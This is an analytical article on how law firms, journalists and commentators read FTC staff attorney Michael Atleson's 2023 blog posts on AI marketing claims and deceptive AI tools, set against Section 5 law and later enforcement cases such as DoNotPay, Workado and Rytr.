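# How lawyers, the press and policy commentators read Michael Atleson's 2023 FTC posts on AI

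## The 2023 posts and the legal standing of a staff blog

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its commissioners vote on whether to sue a company, settle with it or write a rule. Its staff lawyers investigate companies and argue the cases, and the staff also write a Business Blog that explains the law to companies in plain language. In 2023 Michael Atleson, a staff attorney in the FTC's Division of Advertising Practices, wrote a series of posts there about exaggerated claims for AI products, AI tools that help people commit fraud, and chatbots that manipulate their users. Law firms turned the posts into client alerts (short notices about a legal development and how to respond to it), and the press reported them as warnings from the agency, although the commissioners had not voted on them.

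### Atleson and his posts

Atleson joined the FTC in 2006 and stayed for nearly 20 years. *Longtime FTC attorney leaves agency for DLA Piper* (Weingarten, 2025), published in the newsletter FTCWatch, traces his career. He started in the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection, served several times as acting chief of staff of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, and finished as a senior staff attorney in Advertising Practices. In June 2025 he moved to the law firm DLA Piper. His interest in AI grew out of an 82-page report to Congress on using AI against online harms, which the FTC released in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. He told Weingarten that by the end of that work he had "become pretty obsessed with AI".

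The posts are full of films, puns and song lyrics. Atleson credited Lesley Fair, the FTC lawyer who ran the blog for years, and said in the same interview that her jokes and references "really gave me the permission structure" to write as he did. When Aspen Digital, a program of the nonprofit Aspen Institute, put one of the 2023 posts in its Reporting on AI Hall of Fame, the FTC celebrated on the blog and recalled its 2010 promise to offer "a minimum of ho-hum, a maximum of how-to". It also described the AI posts as "clear and unequivocal messages from the FTC to industry". That description is stronger than one would expect for posts signed by a single attorney, and it helps explain why outsiders took them as the view of the whole agency.

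A short biography from his FTC years, *Michael Atleson*, credits him with the whole series, which the blog called "AI and Your Business". The 2023 posts ran as follows:

- 27 February: Atleson (2023), in *Keep your AI claims in check*, told advertisers to have proof for what they claim an AI product can do.
- 20 March: in the FTC's *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones* he told companies that make or sell generative AI to consider how fraudsters might misuse it.
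- 1 May: Atleson, in *The Luring Test*, warned firms against using chatbots to steer people into harmful decisions.
- July: he turned to the marketing of tools that detect AI-written text.
- August: in the FTC's *Can’t lose what you never had* he wrote about what buyers of digital goods really own, and about sellers who pass off AI output as the work of human artists.

*FTC Warns Companies of the Potentially Deceptive Uses of AI Tools* (2023), a notice published by the law firm WilmerHale on 6 April, gives the date of the March post, and the trade publication Computer Weekly gives the date of the May post.

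People who cited or shared the posts tended to leave out Atleson's name. WilmerHale's lawyers used the phrase "the agency cautions". A user of the forum Democratic Underground copied out the February post in full and introduced it as "an official warning from the government - effectively a press release". Advertising lawyers were somewhat more careful. *FTC Issues Informal Guidance on Promoting Digital Products*, an Advertising Law Updates article on the August post, called the guidance "informal" in its headline but then told readers what "the FTC says that you must" do.

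### What Section 5 prohibits

Nearly everything in the posts rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which declares unlawful "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Section 5 mentions no technology and does not define deception. The working definition comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a House committee.

Under that statement, a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC need not show that anyone was fooled. It judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. Atleson illustrated materiality for Weingarten with a shoe ad. Using generative AI to make the background would not by itself get the seller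 into trouble, but showing shoes other than the ones the customer will receive could.

The statement allows puffery, the obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but within limits. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The Commission rejected the defence because the phrase appeared among other grossly exaggerated claims and would make buyers more likely to believe them. The same reasoning could apply to an advertiser who repeats the term "AI" throughout a list of doubtful promises.

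Congress wrote a separate test for unfairness into the Act. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. It can be unfair without involving a false statement. For instance, an ad for home insulation that omits how well the material insulates need not mislead anyone, but the FTC wrote a rule that requires disclosure. It based the general requirement on unfairness because, without a standard way of measuring insulation, buyers could not reasonably avoid choosing badly. In *The Luring Test*, Atleson first summarized the test as whether a practice "causes more harm than good" and then gave it in full. Readers who remember only the summary will miss the requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm.

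Advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. This requirement, called substantiation, is part of the law of deception and unfairness and matters a great deal for AI products. The FTC (1984) reasoned in a policy statement that an objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, so an advertiser without one misleads consumers even if the claim later turns out to be true. For example, a software company that advertises that "tests prove" its program halves the time spent on bookkeeping must have those tests when the ad first runs. If it commissions them afterwards and they support the claim, it has still violated Section 5, although the Commission may well decide that the case is not worth bringing.

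If an ad mentions no particular kind of evidence, the Commission decides how much is required by considering the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think reasonable. Companies therefore can't tell from the statute or the 1984 statement alone how much testing is enough for, say, a chatbot.

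### What binds whom

Companies that want an answer can consult several kinds of document, which differ greatly in legal force. Most of the following comparison comes from the FTC's overview of its powers (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022).

| Document | Who approves it | Whom it binds | Is a breach itself a violation? |
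|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as Section 5 | Congress | Most businesses; banks and common carriers are among the exceptions | Yes |
| Trade regulation rule | The commissioners, after public notice and an opportunity for hearings | Every business within the FTC's jurisdiction | Yes |
| Litigated FTC order | The commissioners, after a trial before an administrative law judge; the company may appeal to a court | The company in the case | Yes |
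| Consent order | The company, which signs it, and the commissioners, who accept it | The company that signed | Yes |
| Commission policy statement | The commissioners | No company | No |
| Staff guidance, such as a blog post | FTC staff, without a vote of the commissioners | No company | No |

The FTC binds a whole industry at once by making rules, which is a slow process. The Commission must have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent, publish advance notice, and offer interested parties an informal hearing with limited cross-examination. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FTC has rarely used this power to define unfair or deceptive practices. That leaves many practices for guidance to address.

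The penalties differ too. A company that breaks a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, of up to $46,517 in 2022 and rising with inflation. A business that breaks a trade regulation rule faces civil penalties if it knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule forbade its conduct. For a first violation of Section 5 alone, the FTC has much weaker tools. It can order the company to stop or ask a court for an injunction. It used to obtain money from first-time violators in the same court actions, until the Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in 2021. To recover money for consumers, the FTC must now first complete an administrative case and issue an order, and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

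Litigated orders can also expose outsiders to civil penalties, an effect the table leaves out. Once the Commission has ruled in a contested case that a practice is unfair or deceptive, it can seek penalties from other companies that engage in the practice with actual knowledge that it is unlawful. The FTC typically proves that knowledge by showing that it had sent the company a copy or synopsis of the ruling. A consent order cannot serve this purpose, because the company settles without admitting liability and the Commission makes no ruling in a contested case. A blog post cannot serve it either, so a company that had read all of Atleson's posts could still lack the kind of notice this provision requires.

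Policy statements do not bind companies, but they carry the authority of a Commission vote. The 1983 letter went out "by direction of the Commission", with two commissioners dissenting, and it records how the majority meant to apply the law. The Commission also issues industry guides, which interpret the law for a particular trade or practice. A company that departs from a guide risks a case under the statute that the guide interprets, not under the guide itself.

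Staff advice ranks below all of these. Under the FTC's procedural rules, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Advisory Opinions*, a business can ask the agency in advance about a course of action. If the Commission itself approves the plan, it will not proceed against a business that disclosed all the relevant facts and relied on the approval in good faith. If only the staff approve the plan, the Commission may later rescind the advice and, where appropriate, bring a case. These rules cover answers to individual requests and do not mention blog posts, but a general post can hardly give a company more protection than a staff letter about its own plans.

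A staff post creates no duty and offers no safe harbour. FTC lawyers cannot win a case by showing that a company ignored Atleson; they have to show that its conduct meets the legal test for deception or unfairness. But the conduct he describes may well meet that test. When he told advertisers in February not to make comparative claims they cannot prove, he was restating the FTC's 1984 statement on advertising substantiation, and a company that disregards the advice probably breaks Section 5. In August he was more tentative, writing that sellers of generative AI "may need to tell customers" whether the training data includes copyrighted material. Whether silence about this deceives customers depends on what they assume and whether they care, and the post does not settle either question. Both pieces of advice are written in the same friendly imperative voice, so readers have to check the law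 to see which has the firmer legal basis.

### Earlier posts and the habit of reading them as warnings

Companies had some experience with such posts before 2023. National Law Review's *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites a 2020 post, *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms*, in which the Bureau of Consumer Protection reminded companies of their duties under credit reporting law when they use automated systems to decide who gets a loan or a job. On 19 April 2021, a staff attorney went further in *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI*, arguing that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could violate Section 5 itself. The attorney told companies to hold themselves accountable, or the FTC might "do it for you".

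In a 2021 essay for The Conversation, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called an FTC attorney's blog post a shot across the bow of the AI industry. Agencies often signal that they are watching a subject, he wrote, but such a direct threat was relatively rare for the FTC. He also considered how much to read into a post by one government attorney. He wrote that FTC staff "generally don't go rogue", and that an attorney who felt free to write so bluntly probably had wider support inside the agency.

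This is a fairly good argument from experience. The people who write such posts belong to the same staff who investigate companies and prosecute cases. Atleson was later lead counsel on the FTC's complaint against Evolv Technology, a seller of weapons-screening systems, over misleading AI claims. A post can therefore be good evidence of what the staff are looking for, but it is weaker evidence of what the commissioners will approve. They must find "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law before the agency can sue, and commissioners change. Calo also had practical doubts, because the FTC was chronically short of staff, especially technologists, and the Supreme Court had just made it harder to recover money. He did not expect a blog post to change the industry overnight, though he would have been equally surprised if the agency had done nothing more.

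The National Law Review article of October 2023 linked the posts to enforcement cases, saying that FTC guidance "tends to preview its enforcement agenda". A commentary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, was more skeptical about the first three posts of that year. It saw "a big difference" between "somewhat grandiose statements" on a blog and actual cases built on the same theories, but still advised companies that market AI tools to study the posts closely.

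## The February post on AI marketing claims: from warning to compliance checklist

Atleson opened *Keep your AI claims in check* with a creature formed of clay, a puppet that becomes a boy and a computer that takes over a spaceship. Such stories, he suggested, prepare people to believe what marketers tell them about AI. He called AI an ambiguous term and a "hot" marketing term, and expected some advertisers to abuse it. Then he listed four things the FTC "may be wondering" about a company that mentions AI in its advertising:

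1. Is the company exaggerating what the product can do? Performance claims need scientific support.
2. Is it promising that the product does something better than a non-AI product? If proof of that is impossible to get, the company should not make the claim.
3. Does it know the reasonably foreseeable risks? A company cannot blame the outside developer who built the technology, or plead that it is a "black box".
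4. Does the product use AI at all? Using an AI tool during development does not count.

Suppose a software company advertises to small restaurants: "Our AI predicts which job applicants will quit within a year, more accurately than any hiring manager." The company needs evidence that its program can predict this, and Atleson gave trustworthy predictions of human behaviour as an example of something computers could not yet generally do. If the company has tested the program only on call-centre workers, it has no proof that it works for waiters. The comparison with hiring managers is even harder to support, because the company would have to test the program against experienced managers judging the same applicants, and beating twenty of them would not prove that it is more accurate than "any" manager.

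The third question covers more than the wording of the ad. If the company licensed the program from another developer and never checked whether it gives older applicants worse scores, the company is still responsible on Atleson's account, even though the ad makes no claim about fairness. Under the fourth, the company could not call the program AI merely because its engineers used a chatbot to write the code.

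### Eight client alerts

Law firms began writing to clients about the post within about a week, in quite different tones. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warns* (2023) compares the post's message to what children learn in kindergarten. Kelley Drye's *FTC Reminds Advertisers to Keep AI Claims in Check* includes a joke about a company whose AI-powered cyborg wreaks havoc on humanity. McDermott Will & Emery's *AI Advertising*, by contrast, is subtitled "The FTC Prepares for Battle", and Freshfields' *The FTC Cautions that Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) calls the post "more of a warning than guidance". The table lists these four with WilmerHale's *FTC Warns Companies About AI Claims*, Crowell & Moring's *Everyone’s Talking AI, Including the FTC* (2023), Cooley's *FTC Warns To ‘Keep Your AI Claims In Check'* (2023) and Reed Smith's *Watch Out For AI Hype*.

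| Firm | Its words for the post | Does it mention staff? | Main advice to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale | "blog post", "guidance", "warning" | No | Understand exactly how the technology works and advertise accordingly; take special care with health data and biometrics |
| Arnold & Porter | "blog post", "latest salvo" | Yes, once | Look at your ads as the FTC would; have the facts to back up comparisons |
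| Freshfields | "press release", "statement" | No | Do not exaggerate; prove comparisons; consider disclosing risks |
| Crowell & Moring | "business guidance", "post" | Names the Division of Advertising Practices | Hold proof before the ad runs; check training data, privacy notices and models |
| Cooley | "Business Blog guidance" | Yes, repeatedly | Test comparative claims; assess risks; check for discriminatory results |
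| Kelley Drye | "post on the FTC's Business Blog" | No | Support claims and disclose material limitations |
| McDermott Will & Emery | "guidance" | No | Substantiate every reasonable reading of a claim; know the product's limits |
| Reed Smith | "blog post" | No | Do not overstate; watch credit, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property law too |

None of the eight firms named Atleson or told clients that the commissioners had not voted on the post. Cooley came closest, referring to "the FTC staff author". Arnold & Porter quoted "the FTC staff's words" under the third question but cited "the agency's position" under the fourth.

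The firms also changed Atleson's points when they passed them on. He had written that performance claims would be deceptive if they apply only to certain users or conditions. Taken literally, that is too strict, because an advertiser may make a limited claim if it states the limits clearly. Cooley added this qualification in brackets. Freshfields turned the question about knowing the risks into advice to consider disclosing them, which Atleson had not suggested. Crowell & Moring left the question about exaggeration out of its list and spent most of the alert on training data, privacy requests and state law. Reed Smith began its list with racially biased algorithms, a subject of the 2021 post. A client who read only one of these alerts could not easily have told whether a given piece of advice came from the February post, older guidance or the law firm.

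Reporters were more careful to name the author but more likely to overstate the official status of his post. Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims*, MarTech's *FTC warns tech companies about over-hyping AI claims* and PC Gamer's *Stop exaggerating about AI, US government warns tech companies* all name Atleson, but their headlines attribute the warning to the agency or the whole government. PC Gamer corrected this in its second sentence, describing a polite, "business-friendly note from a lawyer". MarTech presented the post's questions as criteria that the FTC "will use", where Atleson had written "may be wondering, among other things". Bloomberg Government's column *Contractors, FTC Is Watching for False AI Claims* went further and told government contractors that the FTC had announced it "will pursue" unfounded AI claims.

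### From questions to recommendations

By the summer, lawyers were using the post as a source on what the law requires. Holland & Knight (2023) wrote in July that a claim is deceptive "if it lacks scientific support" or applies only to certain users. This turned Atleson's sentence about AI performance claims into a general definition, although Section 5 requires a reasonable basis, which for many ordinary claims need not be scientific. Crowell & Moring's alert reappeared that summer as a law journal article, *Everyone’s Talking AI, Including the Federal Trade Commission* (State, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023).

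The law firm Mintz made the same shift over three newsletters. In Mintz's *The FTC Is Lurking* (2023), published in July, the lawyers named Atleson and his division but also took the agency's blog posts as proof of "the current Commission's resolve". On 1 September, after the FTC's first case over AI claims, Mintz's *FTC Files Complaint on AI-Related Misleading Claims* (2023) said that the FTC had "followed through on its promise". A week later Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *AI Regulation is Here. Are you Prepared?*, presented the four questions as "four recommendations" for avoiding the defendants' position. They rewrote each question as an instruction and expanded the third, in which Atleson had asked whether companies know the risks, by telling companies to "consider and address" them.

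The FTC encouraged this use. When it announced a group of AI cases in September 2024, Ensor (2024) repeated in *Operation AI Comply*, on the Business Blog, that FTC technologists can check whether a product contains AI, and that using an AI tool to develop a product does not mean the product contains AI. She recommended Atleson's series to companies that wanted to avoid "getting swept up" in enforcement. In August 2026, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) gave Holland & Knight's clients similar advice without mentioning Atleson. It advised them to check that they can substantiate their AI claims, to separate present abilities from future plans, and to keep test records from the time of the claim.

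### How much of it was old law

Some lawyers called the post a reminder, and Atleson himself wrote that "this message is not new". Kelley Drye agreed, and PC Gamer recalled an earlier $2 million settlement with the maker of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games. The lawyers were right about the first two questions, which a competent advertising lawyer could have written without knowing about ChatGPT.

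The fourth question also rests on an old rule, that a seller may not advertise an ingredient the product lacks. To apply it to AI, someone must decide what counts as AI. Cooley warned that it is hard to know what proof would satisfy the FTC when the term is so ambiguous. The firm then took a working test from Atleson's loose description of AI as techniques that use computation for tasks such as predictions, decisions or recommendations. A decades-old credit-scoring formula is AI by that test. The restaurant software in the example would probably count as AI too, even if it only added up points under fixed rules, though a buyer might well feel cheated.

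"Old law" describes the third question, about risks, least well. A company that says nothing about safety or bias has made no express claim about them to substantiate. If its product then harms people, the FTC would probably have to prove unfairness. Atleson told companies that they "need to know" the risks before releasing a product, but did not mention the unfairness test. The nearest case on the FTC's 2024 list of AI matters is against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in its shops but did not advertise the technology. The FTC alleged that it lacked reasonable safeguards. Fleischaker's practical steps cover the other three questions fairly well but include nothing on foreseeable risks.

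Even where the law was old, companies learned from the post that staff were looking at AI advertising in particular and that the agency had technologists who could inspect a product.

### Detection tools and digital ownership

*Watching the detectives*, Atleson's July post, covers only AI detectors. Its subtitle refers to "suspicious marketing claims for tools that spot AI-generated content". The first question in the February post is easy to apply to them because anyone can measure a detector's accuracy. A seller who advertises 98% accuracy needs tests that show 98% on the kind of text its customers will submit.

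The August post on digital ownership went further from the original four questions. Atleson conceded that intellectual property rights are generally outside the FTC's consumer protection work, but said the agency could act when companies mislead people about what they are buying or who made it. He had precedents for part of this. In 2008 the FTC settled with Sony BMG over software that limited how buyers could use their CDs, and its staff resolved a similar matter over baseball videos that customers had supposedly come to "own". He had no such precedent for telling AI companies that they may need to disclose copyrighted training data, so he relied on an analogy with cases about how products were made, such as those on environmental claims.

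Lawyers treated this post much as they had treated the February one. Fenwick's *Creativity and Technology* calls it a "warning shot". WilmerHale (2023) told clients in October that failing to disclose copyrighted training material "may violate Section 5". This keeps Atleson's "may" but attributes the caution to the FTC. Kelley Drye's headline, *FTC Warns That Deceptive AI Content Ownership Claims Violate the FTC Act*, would be true of deceptive claims on any subject. In a comment under the post, one reader called it "totally confusing" and said it had told readers almost nothing. Another replied that its four closing bullet points succinctly outlined "the FTC's position".

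### The cases that followed

The FTC sued Automators on 8 August 2023, just over five months after the February post. The company and its affiliates sold business opportunities in the form of online stores that were supposed to earn money for investors. According to National Law Review's *The FTC and the Mere Mention of AI* (2023), customers paid between $10,000 and $125,000. One ad said that the company's AI tools were "helping students achieve over $10,000/month in sales". The FTC alleged that most customers never recouped their investment and put the total harm at more than $22 million. Three days after the FTC sued, a federal court temporarily halted the business.

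Mintz called this the Commission's first individual case about AI-related misrepresentations, and the lawyers quoted in Mondaq's *When the FTC Says AI Stands for Allegedly Inaccurate* saw it as "following on the heels" of the agency's warnings. National Law Review objected that the case "hardly involves AI at all". Kelley Drye's *Can't Lie About Your AI* took a middle view, calling the AI claims "only part of the alleged deception". The ads themselves support the objection, because their promise of $10,000 a month would still be false if they never mentioned AI. The FTC also relied on the Business Opportunity Rule, which governs what sellers of such schemes must disclose and has nothing to do with AI.

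The same test divides the cases in Operation AI Comply, the group of five that the FTC announced on 25 September 2024. Three of them resemble Automators:

- Ascend Ecom allegedly took at least $25 million from people who expected AI-powered online stores to bring them a passive income.
- Ecommerce Empire Builders advertised $10,000 a month, and the FTC alleged that it had no evidence for the figure.
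- FBA Machine, which the FTC had already sued in June, allegedly cost customers more than $15.9 million.

DoNotPay is closer to what Atleson described. It sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised that customers could "sue for assault without a lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had not tested whether its chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's and had not hired any lawyers. This fits the second February question almost word for word, because DoNotPay claimed without proof that its AI equaled or replaced the non-AI alternative. The company agreed to pay $193,000, to warn past subscribers and to stop claiming that it can substitute for any professional service unless it has evidence. The fifth case, against the review-writing tool Rytr, concerned what customers could do with the product. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024)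 set Rytr apart and placed the other four cases "squarely within the FTC's enforcement tradition".

The closest match came in April 2025 and involved a product from the July post. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate at telling human writing from AI writing. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, which the head of its consumer protection bureau compared to a coin toss. The underlying model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. According to the complaint, as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado had not built or trained the model and had not tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text that its users typically submitted. The case fits the first February question and comes close to the third, a warning about technology bought from someone else. It too fails the deletion test,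 because both the product and the claim depend on AI.

### Counting the cases, and what caused them

In *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*, Atleson (August 2025) counted at least 13 FTC cases since 2023 over deceptive claims about AI or other automated tools. AI washing means claiming AI that a product lacks, or overstating what its AI can do. He noted that the four most recent cases all concerned products sold to businesses, for weapons screening, facial recognition, web accessibility and text detection.

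Later counts of AI-washing cases are hard to reconcile. Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New “AI Washing” Case* describes the FTC's 25 August 2025 complaint against Air AI, a seller of business coaching and automated sales agents, as the third such case under the Trump administration. In 2026, Fleischaker wrote that in 2025 the FTC had begun "more than a dozen" cases associated with AI washing. Both can be right only if the FTC filed many more in the last four months of 2025 or if Fleischaker used a looser definition. Her figure covers only 2025, so it is not a running total and should not be added to Atleson's 13.

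Enforcement continued after the change of administration. All five Democratic and Republican commissioners had voted for the DoNotPay case and the three earnings cases. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, wrote in the DoNotPay case that businesses exploiting AI hype "should expect a knock on the door". He later became chairman, and the commission voted 3-0 for the Workado case. In April 2026 he told a Senate committee that pursuing deceptive sellers encourages growth in the AI market. Common Dreams reported that the administration also deleted AI-related posts from Lina Khan's years as chair, so support for the cases did not depend on approval of the blog posts.

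The February post was a good forecast of these cases, but the cases do not show that the post caused them. The people behind Automators had run similar businesses since early 2020, and the FTC has long pursued false earnings claims. Once AI became a fashionable selling point, such schemes were bound to mention it, and the FTC would probably have sued them even if Atleson had written nothing. The post and the cases also have an obvious common source in the FTC's staff. The Workado case came from outside Atleson's division, and its lead attorney worked in the FTC's Northwest Region.

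Proving that the post caused an investigation would require something like an internal memo showing that staff opened one because of it. The public evidence of influence is much thinner, and consists mainly of Ensor's reuse of Atleson's wording in 2024. A later case that matches a warning is not enough to show causation. For example, Atleson's 2025 article named productivity claims and agentic AI (systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) as likely targets. DLA Piper's *FTC’s latest AI-washing case* (2025) noted that the Air AI case followed within three weeks and involved both. Atleson was by then a private lawyer, and his article is unlikely to have prompted the complaint, but he knew the agency well enough to anticipate what it would do.

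The posts' effect on companies that changed their advertising is even harder to see, because a company that drops a doubtful claim does not appear in any list of cases. Workado seems not to have heeded the posts. According to the FTC's complaint, in October 2023, three months after Atleson's post on AI detectors, the company's website still described its detector as trained on blogs and Wikipedia.

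## The March post on tools that can deceive: did it reach too far?

Atleson's February post was about sellers who exaggerate what their AI can do. His FTC post of 20 March 2023, *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones*, was about products that may work exactly as advertised but help their users cheat other people. Suppose a company sells voice-cloning software without lying to anyone about it. Most customers use it to narrate videos, but a few use it to phone pensioners, who have never heard of the company, and pose as a grandchild who urgently needs money.

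Section 5 can still apply, Atleson wrote, if the tool is "effectively designed to deceive", even where deception is not its "intended or sole purpose". He included companies that use such a tool as well as those that make or sell it. He did not explain what makes a tool "effectively" designed to deceive, or name the legal theory he had in mind. Most of the post is practical advice, arranged under four questions:

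1. Should the company offer the product at all? It should consider the reasonably foreseeable ways people could misuse it, starting at the design stage, and ask whether the risks are too high to sell it.
2. Is it reducing the risks before release? Warning customers is "hardly sufficient". Safeguards should be built in and hard for others to remove.
3. Is it relying too much on detecting fakes after release? By the time someone spots a fake, the fraudsters have often moved on.
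4. Is it misleading people itself, for instance with a celebrity deepfake in an advertisement?

Under this advice, the voice-cloning company would need to do more than forbid impersonation in its terms of service. It might make each customer read a random sentence aloud, so that nobody could clone a stranger's voice from an old recording. If it found no effective safeguard, it would have to consider dropping the product.

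### How law firms passed it on

Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers copied much of the post almost word for word in Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Cautions Against Use of AI Designed to Deceive*, but made it firmer in places. "Hardly sufficient" became "not sufficient", and deterrence measures became "necessary". Atleson had written that misleading consumers with deepfakes or fake profiles "could result" in enforcement, but the firm told advertisers that such ads "will violate the law".

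Fox Rothschild's alert on JD Supra, *The Use of Deepfakes and Voice Clones*, begins with Atleson's sentence about tools designed to deceive and concludes, "Therefore, it applies to deepfakes and voice clones". That doesn't follow, because his sentence covers only tools that are effectively designed to deceive, and voice cloning can also give a voice back to someone who has lost theirs. The firm also matched his questions to European law with asides such as "Hello GDPR", which put a staff lawyer's suggestions next to binding duties.

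Fenwick's *FTC Takes Aim Against Deceptive AI Practices* turned the first question into an instruction that a company that finds the danger too great "should not make or sell the product". Fenwick's lawyers left out the sentence about Section 5, so their readers got a list of duties without the legal claim behind it. They also changed the third question, in which Atleson had warned against relying on detection after release, and told developers to try to detect potential misuse before release.

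None of the three firms explained when a supplier is legally responsible for what its customers do. JD Supra's *Deciphering the Recent FTC Trilogy* came closest. It told toolmakers that the agency had "legal theories" for such cases, even where the maker meant no harm, but did not describe those theories.

### When a supplier answers for its customers' deception

The theory that best fits Atleson's sentence is means and instrumentalities, which makes a business liable for supplying others with the means to deceive consumers. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traced it to a 1922 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*. A clothing company had falsely labelled its goods as wool and argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought from it knew the labels were false. The Court held the company responsible because it had given the shops the means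 to defraud their customers.

To use the theory, the FTC normally starts by showing that consumers were deceived, for example by the false wool label in the shop. It then shows that the defendant supplied something that made the deception possible. Finally, it has to show why the supplier, and not just the shop, should be held responsible. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (December 2025) lists three accepted situations for holding the supplier responsible and leaves room for others.

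| What the business supplies | Example | Why it is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing material | A manufacturer gives retailers a misleading list price, which they repeat to shoppers | The misleading statement is its own |
| An inherently deceptive product | A firm makes punch boards for shops to use in illegal lotteries | The product has no legitimate use |
| An ordinary product or service | A clockmaker licenses its famous trademark to a firm that passes off other clocks as the clockmaker's | It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive |

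Ferguson conceded that the doctrine "becomes less coherent the closer one looks", because courts sometimes treat the supplier as a wrongdoer in its own right and sometimes as an accomplice.

Atleson's statement that deception need not be the tool's intended purpose was well supported, because a supplier with reason to know of a customer's fraud can be liable without wanting it to happen. But his words "or sole" also take in products with legitimate uses, which the second row of the table does not cover. His emphasis on foreseeable misuse also goes beyond the third row, because the voice-cloning company can foresee that somebody among a million customers will commit fraud and still have no reason to suspect any particular one.

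Atleson's wording is narrower than the doctrine in one respect. A trademark licence is not "effectively designed to deceive", but the clockmaker was still liable because it knew about the fraud and did nothing.

The FTC can also use the unfairness test, which Atleson seems to have had in mind when he mentioned past cases against businesses that released harmful technologies without reasonable precautions. Foreseeable harm and inexpensive safeguards matter more directly under that test, though the agency must still show likely injury and weigh it against the benefits.

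### Rytr and its review generator

The FTC applied both theories to an AI toolmaker in September 2024. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, blogs and story plots. From April 2021 they also included "Testimonial & Review". A user typed in a few words, chose a tone and received up to three reviews to copy. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool produced a review in which a delighted owner said their dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

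A Rytr subscriber could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each produced more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied its users with the means to deceive and that offering the service was unfair. It also alleged that the review-writing feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use". But it did not allege that anyone had posted any of the reviews, or that Rytr knew what its subscribers did with them.

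The commissioners approved the complaint and a settlement 3–2. Only the dissenters issued statements, so the complaint and the press release are the best evidence of what the majority thought. The majority's theory was that a service that invents convincing details in unlimited quantities will probably flood the market with fake reviews. Shoppers can't tell them from real ones, and honest businesses lose sales. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC announcement that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

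According to the Federal Register (2024) notice, the settlement barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews. It was to last 20 years and did not restrict Rytr's other use cases.

Arnold & Porter, which had set Rytr apart from the rest of Operation AI Comply, called the case "an aggressive expansion". Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* explained that the FTC usually pairs a means and instrumentalities count with an allegation that someone actually deceived consumers. In Rytr, the FTC made no such allegation and relied partly on reviews that, according to the firm, FTC investigators had generated.

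Public comments were divided. Consumer Reports (2024) urged the Commission to approve the settlement because the likely use of the service would cause "substantial and foreseeable consumer injury". Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed the damage that fake reviews do to honest businesses as well as shoppers. In its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), the software industry association SIIA instead cited the dissenters' point that the harms were speculative. Paul Lekas, writing for the same association, objected that no jurisdiction had gone so far as to "effectively ban generative AI" over text that somebody might use to deceive. That overstates what the FTC did, since Rytr could still sell a general writing assistant. The Commission made the order final in December 2024, again by 3 to 2.

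### The two dissents

Ferguson considered the accepted forms of liability and found that none applied to Rytr. The company had made no false statement. Its tool had an obvious honest use, because a real customer could correct the draft before posting it. And the FTC had not shown that Rytr knew of any deception. If selling something that people could use to deceive were enough, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too. He compared the case to the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that selling Betamax video recorders did not violate copyright law merely because some buyers recorded programmes illegally. He also thought restricting a writing tool raised free speech problems.

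He had a precedent that was particularly awkward for the majority. In an early version of its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, the Commission had proposed to cover anyone who supplied the means of impersonation. Commenters warned that this would catch unwitting suppliers, and the Commission removed that provision. Early in 2024 it proposed a version limited to suppliers who know or have reason to know of the misuse. TechRadar's *The FTC bans AI impersonations of individuals* quotes the agency giving AI platforms that create images, video or text as an example of a supplier it could cover. So for voice clones and deepfakes, the main subject of Atleson's post, the Commission had already proposed the knowledge requirement that it left out of the Rytr complaint.

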